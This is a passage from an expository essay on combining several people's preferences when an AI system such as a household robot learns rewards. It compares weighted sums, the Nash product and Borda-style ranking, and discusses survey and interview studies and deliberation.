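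There is also a dispute over whether the utilities being summed measure well-being. Suppose someone is indifferent between ten more years of life and a 50% chance of 25 more years, with immediate death otherwise. In expected utility theory, ten years is then worth half as much to that person as 25. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that this number describes choices under risk and may not measure how well the person's life goes. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning on this point before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one. Maximum-entropy IRL introduces another scale, based on how consistently people choose.

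The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) finds that when parties have different beliefs, the weights should no longer be fixed. The best policy gives more weight over time to those whose beliefs predict events better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that the utility functions must also be correct. If IRL has wrongly inferred what a household wants, a weighted sum may favour an option that everyone dislikes.

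Differences in patience also cause problems. Pitis imagines an agent that either plays or works each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, while work gives 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1 in total, working forever is worth 3, and playing for one day before working forever is worth 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it plays forever, the worst of these options.

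Under mild technical conditions, Pitis proves that if discount factors can differ, no overall ranking can satisfy expected utility theory, rank two options equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them, and produce plans that stay consistent over time. Letting rewards depend on what has already happened solves the problem but requires one extra parameter per goal. Averaging reward functions and giving the robot a single discount factor also makes its plans consistent, but it replaces people's attitudes to waiting with the designer's.

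### Equality and agreement

Egalitarians can reject the first premise or the third. Suppose places 2 and 4 are equally good overall. The first premise implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than going to place 2, although only the toss gives both groups a chance. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967. The third premise makes the toss exactly as good as place 3, although the toss leaves one group with everything and the other with nothing. Greaves notes that someone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject that premise. A utilitarian could reply that if people mind being left with nothing, their utilities should already reflect it.

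Contractualists look for an option that everyone could agree to. One common formula is the *Nash product*, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, so an option scores badly if it leaves anyone with almost nothing. When groups differ in size, the formula raises each group's utility to the power of its share of the population. The table applies three rules to groups A and B, which make up 70% and 30% of households, in the case where only the exact place counts and the robot can divide its days between places.

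| What the robot maximises | Days at place 2 | Days at place 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | 100% | 0% |
| Nash product | 70% | 30% |
| Reward of the worse-off group | 50% | 50% |

If the robot spends a share x of its days at place 2, the Nash product is x^0.7 × (1 − x)^0.3, which is largest at x = 0.7. Maximizing it therefore gives each group its share of the days, even though the two groups disagree about the same choice every day.

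### Which compromises do people endorse?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose between such rules without naming them. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and they had to pick the "best compromise". The proposals would reduce waiting times, travel times or costs, or lengthen lives. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

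The survey had four versions, with 102 participants in each. One version had only text, and the others added one or both of two charts that showed the sums as areas and the products as volumes. When the two rules favoured different proposals, 54% of the 216 answers in the text-only version went to the larger product and 17% to the larger sum. Random guessing would have given each 33%. With charts, 67% to 76% of answers went to the larger product and 11% to 18% to the larger sum. Participants also preferred the product to maximising the lowest benefit and to sums with a penalty for inequality.

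This is good evidence that many people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence that they favour the Nash product in particular. In the text-only version, when both rules picked the same proposal, only 42% of answers agreed with them. Many participants may therefore have been confused or using some other criterion. The phrase "best compromise" may also have encouraged them to spread the benefits. The participants were all adults in the US. Because the groups in the scenarios were equal in size, the answers don't show how much a majority should count.

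The choice of rule may also matter less often than the survey suggests. Moore and colleagues estimate that the sum and the product give different results in 0.7% of cases based on the Moral Machine data, but in 15% of those from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas.

People's preferences about rules are relevant if consent matters. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) cites surveys of voters' opinions about voting rules going back to 2003. But if people disagree about which rule to use, combining their opinions requires another rule. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) relays Seth Baum's argument that the designer's choice of rule is unavoidably a moral one.

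### Each rule needs something that behaviour doesn't reveal

The option that a weighted sum selects depends on the scale of each group's rewards but not on constants added to them. For the Nash product, the reverse is true. Multiplying one group's rewards by ten multiplies every option's product by ten, so the winner stays the same, but adding a constant can change it. If every proposal in the cost example saved each group $50 more, the unequal proposal would have the larger product, 1,162,851 against 1,030,301.

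A designer who uses the Nash product has to decide what counts as zero utility for each demonstrator. Bargaining theorists usually set it at what each party would get without an agreement. Behaviour alone may not reveal this baseline, or the common scale needed to add utilities across demonstrators.

Alamdari and colleagues avoid both problems by using only each person's ranking of policies. A policy's rank for a person is the share of all possible policies, including those that choose at random, that are worse for that person. Adding up these ranks gives a version of the Borda count. For groups A and B, if the robot chooses one of the five places each day, this rule sends it to place 2 on 57% of days and to place 4 on 43%.

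They also adapt a fairness condition called the *proportional veto core*, which lets 30% of people block roughly the 30% of policies they like least. In this example, it requires the robot to go to place 4 on at least 8.5% of days.

Using ranks has its own weakness, because the result depends on which options exist. Without places 1 and 5, which neither group wants, the same Borda rule would divide the days 70–30 instead of 57–43.

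### Who took part, and what could they express?

A rule that is fair to demonstrators can still be unfair to everyone else. A household robot learns from the people who steer it by remote control. Cleaners, visitors and small children also live with its choices but may never steer it, so giving every owner equal weight still gives their preferences none. Gabriel cites Baum's argument that social choice theory can't settle whose views count, how to measure them or how to combine them.

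A developer can invite more people to demonstrate or give more weight to groups with few demonstrators. Both steps help once someone has decided who is affected and who may speak for those who can't demonstrate. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* suggests that existing legal duties to treat beneficiaries impartially could guide part of the answer. Those duties are most useful when the beneficiaries are already known.

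Someone also has to choose the features before any averaging. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the US about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants imagined being on a hospital committee, discussed which facts about patients should count, and then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons.

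Nearly everyone rejected race, gender, religion and sexual orientation as criteria. They disagreed about obesity, criminal records and whether a patient has dependents. If the designer includes criminal records as a feature, people who object to using them can only give them a weight of zero, and the average will still reflect other people's weights.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A linear model has to give a second dependent the same weight as the first. Some also used the same feature for different reasons. Several thought past smoking mattered because it might predict how well a patient would look after the kidney, while others held patients responsible for it. These two groups might agree about current smokers but disagree about someone who quit years ago.

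Designers can reply that better features, such as a yes-or-no feature for dependents, would solve some of this, and that simple models often predict well, as linear weights did in the heart-transplant study. Keswani and colleagues think accurate predictions aren't enough, because people may not trust a system that reaches their conclusions in a different way.

### Choices that change on reflection

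The interviews also raise doubts about whether choices reveal considered values. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. One participant first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. A learner that saw only the choices might treat such a change as noise and average the two views. If the person changed their mind for a good reason, the later view is better evidence of what they value.

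The study probably makes people's preferences look less stable than they usually are. The researchers chose two of the three comparisons because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. With 20 participants, the study can show that these problems occur but not how common they are. Some changes of mind do cancel out across a large population. But they don't when reflection moves most people in the same direction, and averaging more unreflective choices can't correct for that.

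### Should people deliberate first?

Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. Feffer and colleagues cite arguments that discussion combined with voting leads to better results than voting alone, and doubt that a better formula could reconcile conflicting values by itself. Gabriel describes how people could settle on principles through discussion, voting and civic engagement, as an alternative to continually adding up views.

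Deliberation could help people who are trying to estimate the same thing, because they can share information and correct one another's mistakes. It could also help people in a dispute, because they can explain what they would accept. Groups A and B might discover that place 3 is acceptable to both, which a robot couldn't learn from watching them go to places 2 and 4. They could also agree on the features, the rule and the weights before anyone fits a reward function, so that the result is based on their consent as well as their data.

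Interviews and assemblies take much longer than surveys, so Keswani and colleagues propose adding short discussions to surveys instead of replacing them. Discussion can also make people's errors less independent. If one confident speaker persuades a hundred others, their 101 votes may contain little more information than one vote. A developer could reduce this risk by collecting choices privately before and after the discussion and comparing them.

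Deliberation may also fail to produce agreement. People who understand each other perfectly can still want the robot in different places, and someone will then have to choose a rule.
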